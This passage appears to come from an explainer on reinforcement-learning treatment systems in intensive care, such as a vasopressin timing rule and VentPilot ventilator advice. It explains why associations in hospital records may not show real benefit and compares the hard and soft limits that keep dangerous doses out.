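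Counting dangerous choices is a better test than estimating survival, because it doesn't require predicting what would have happened to the patient. But it covers only hazards the experts thought of. Changing the reward also leaves the hazardous doses available, whereas an action mask built from the same four definitions would have removed them.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add another, vasopressin, if norepinephrine isn't enough. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin. According to Frost and colleagues' table, the study used four sets of US hospital records, divided into one-hour steps, and tested the rule only on past data.

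The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death, adjusted for recorded differences between patients, were about a fifth lower when the doctors' decision resembled the rule.

The program recommends only when to start one drug, vasopressin, so its result is easier to interpret than the AI Clinician's, and it can't recommend an extreme dose. A doctor could also follow the rule without a computer choosing every treatment. But following it would nearly triple the use of vasopressin by giving it to patients whose doctors saw no need for it, and the drug can cut off blood flow to the fingers or the gut.

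The lower death rate may also be due to faster care overall. A team that adds vasopressin early may be quicker to give antibiotics and call for senior help too. If the records don't show how quickly a team works, statistical adjustment can't separate the benefit of the drug from the benefit of faster care.

### VentPilot and earlier ventilator studies

VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, the study covered 4,296 adults. The researchers used 3,002 of them to develop the system, 283 for a test at Seoul National University Hospital, and 1,011 for a test at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

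Researchers compared VentPilot's advice with the treatment doctors had already given, so VentPilot did not guide any of these patients' care. Patients whose care was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are the days, usually out of the first 28, on which a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. Three to five more would be a large benefit if VentPilot had caused it.

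An invented example shows how such a gap can arise when the advice makes no difference. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have lungs that recover easily and half do not, and that the ventilator settings have no effect on either group. Doctors use standard settings, which VentPilot also recommends, more often for the easy patients:

| Patients | Ventilator-free days | Care close to the advice | Care far from it |
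|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 350 | 150 |
| Difficult | 8 | 150 | 350 |
| Average ventilator-free days | | 16.4 | 11.6 |

Patients whose care was close to the advice had 4.8 more ventilator-free days than other patients, even though the advice had no effect. The researchers weighted the patients to make the two groups more alike, but weighting removes the whole gap only if the records show which patients are difficult to treat.

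Nonalgorithmic adds that a separate analysis using fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the doctors. That result is in units of the study's reward and isn't the source of the 5.0-day figure. It also depends on the same records, so it can have the same blind spots. VentPilot's developers acknowledge these limits and call for further clinical evaluation.

Earlier ventilator studies reported similar results. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, estimated a score of 83.3 for their policy, VentAI, against 51.1 for doctors. VentAI chose small breath volumes about three times as often as doctors did and changed the settings more often, so fewer past patients' records can be used to check whether it works. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* covers patients waking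 from anaesthesia. There too, outcomes were worse when the doctors' settings were further from the program's, though difficult patients could also produce that pattern.

Yan and colleagues' estimate that the death rate from sepsis would fall to 1.38% is even less direct evidence about real patients, because it came from a simulator fitted to records. None of these figures measures what happens when a doctor follows the program's advice.

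### What kept the dangerous actions out?

The systems rely on quite different protections:

| System | What limits its choices | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin program | a range of 1–40 units; a doctor's approval | hard, but very wide |
| | training towards doctors' usual doses | soft |
| Brain stimulation | a maximum that clinicians set for each patient | hard |
| Bladder training | a fixed list, preset ranges and rules for each patient | hard |
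| AI Clinician | removal of treatments with fewer than five uses in a state | hard, but based on rarity |
| Vasopressin rule | a choice only of when to start | hard |
| VentPilot | intensive-care doctors' preferences, used in training | soft |

A doctor's veto works only if the doctor has time to use it. Reviewing insulin doses twice a day is practical, but the brain stimulator makes 450 decisions in 15 minutes, so it needs limits that work without supervision. Doctors also miss some errors. If a program recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions and doctors catch 90% of these, patients still receive a dangerous dose once in 10,000 decisions. With 18 decisions per patient, that would affect about 180 in every 100,000 patients.

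Doctors may also become less vigilant as they get used to a program. When Wang and colleagues tried their insulin program on a ward before the trial, doctors adopted more of its plans after a few weeks of working with it. They may have learned that the advice was good, or they may have started checking it less carefully. We can't tell which from the adoption rate alone.

None of the three trials used sparsemax, a bounded q-Gaussian or any other policy that uses estimated values to decide which actions to exclude. Gao and colleagues chose a deterministic policy, which isn't sparse because it never varies its choice. They thought its effectiveness would be easier to demonstrate in the clinic.

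Two simpler policies do fit the definition. The random controller that collected Gao and colleagues' early data varied the strength only within a set range. Fan and colleagues' app usually picks the change with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability it tries another from the permitted list. (They also write that the app learns without exploring on patients. This seems to refer only to how it estimates the values, since trying another option on a patient is exploration.) In both cases people decided what to exclude, and the program chose among the rest.
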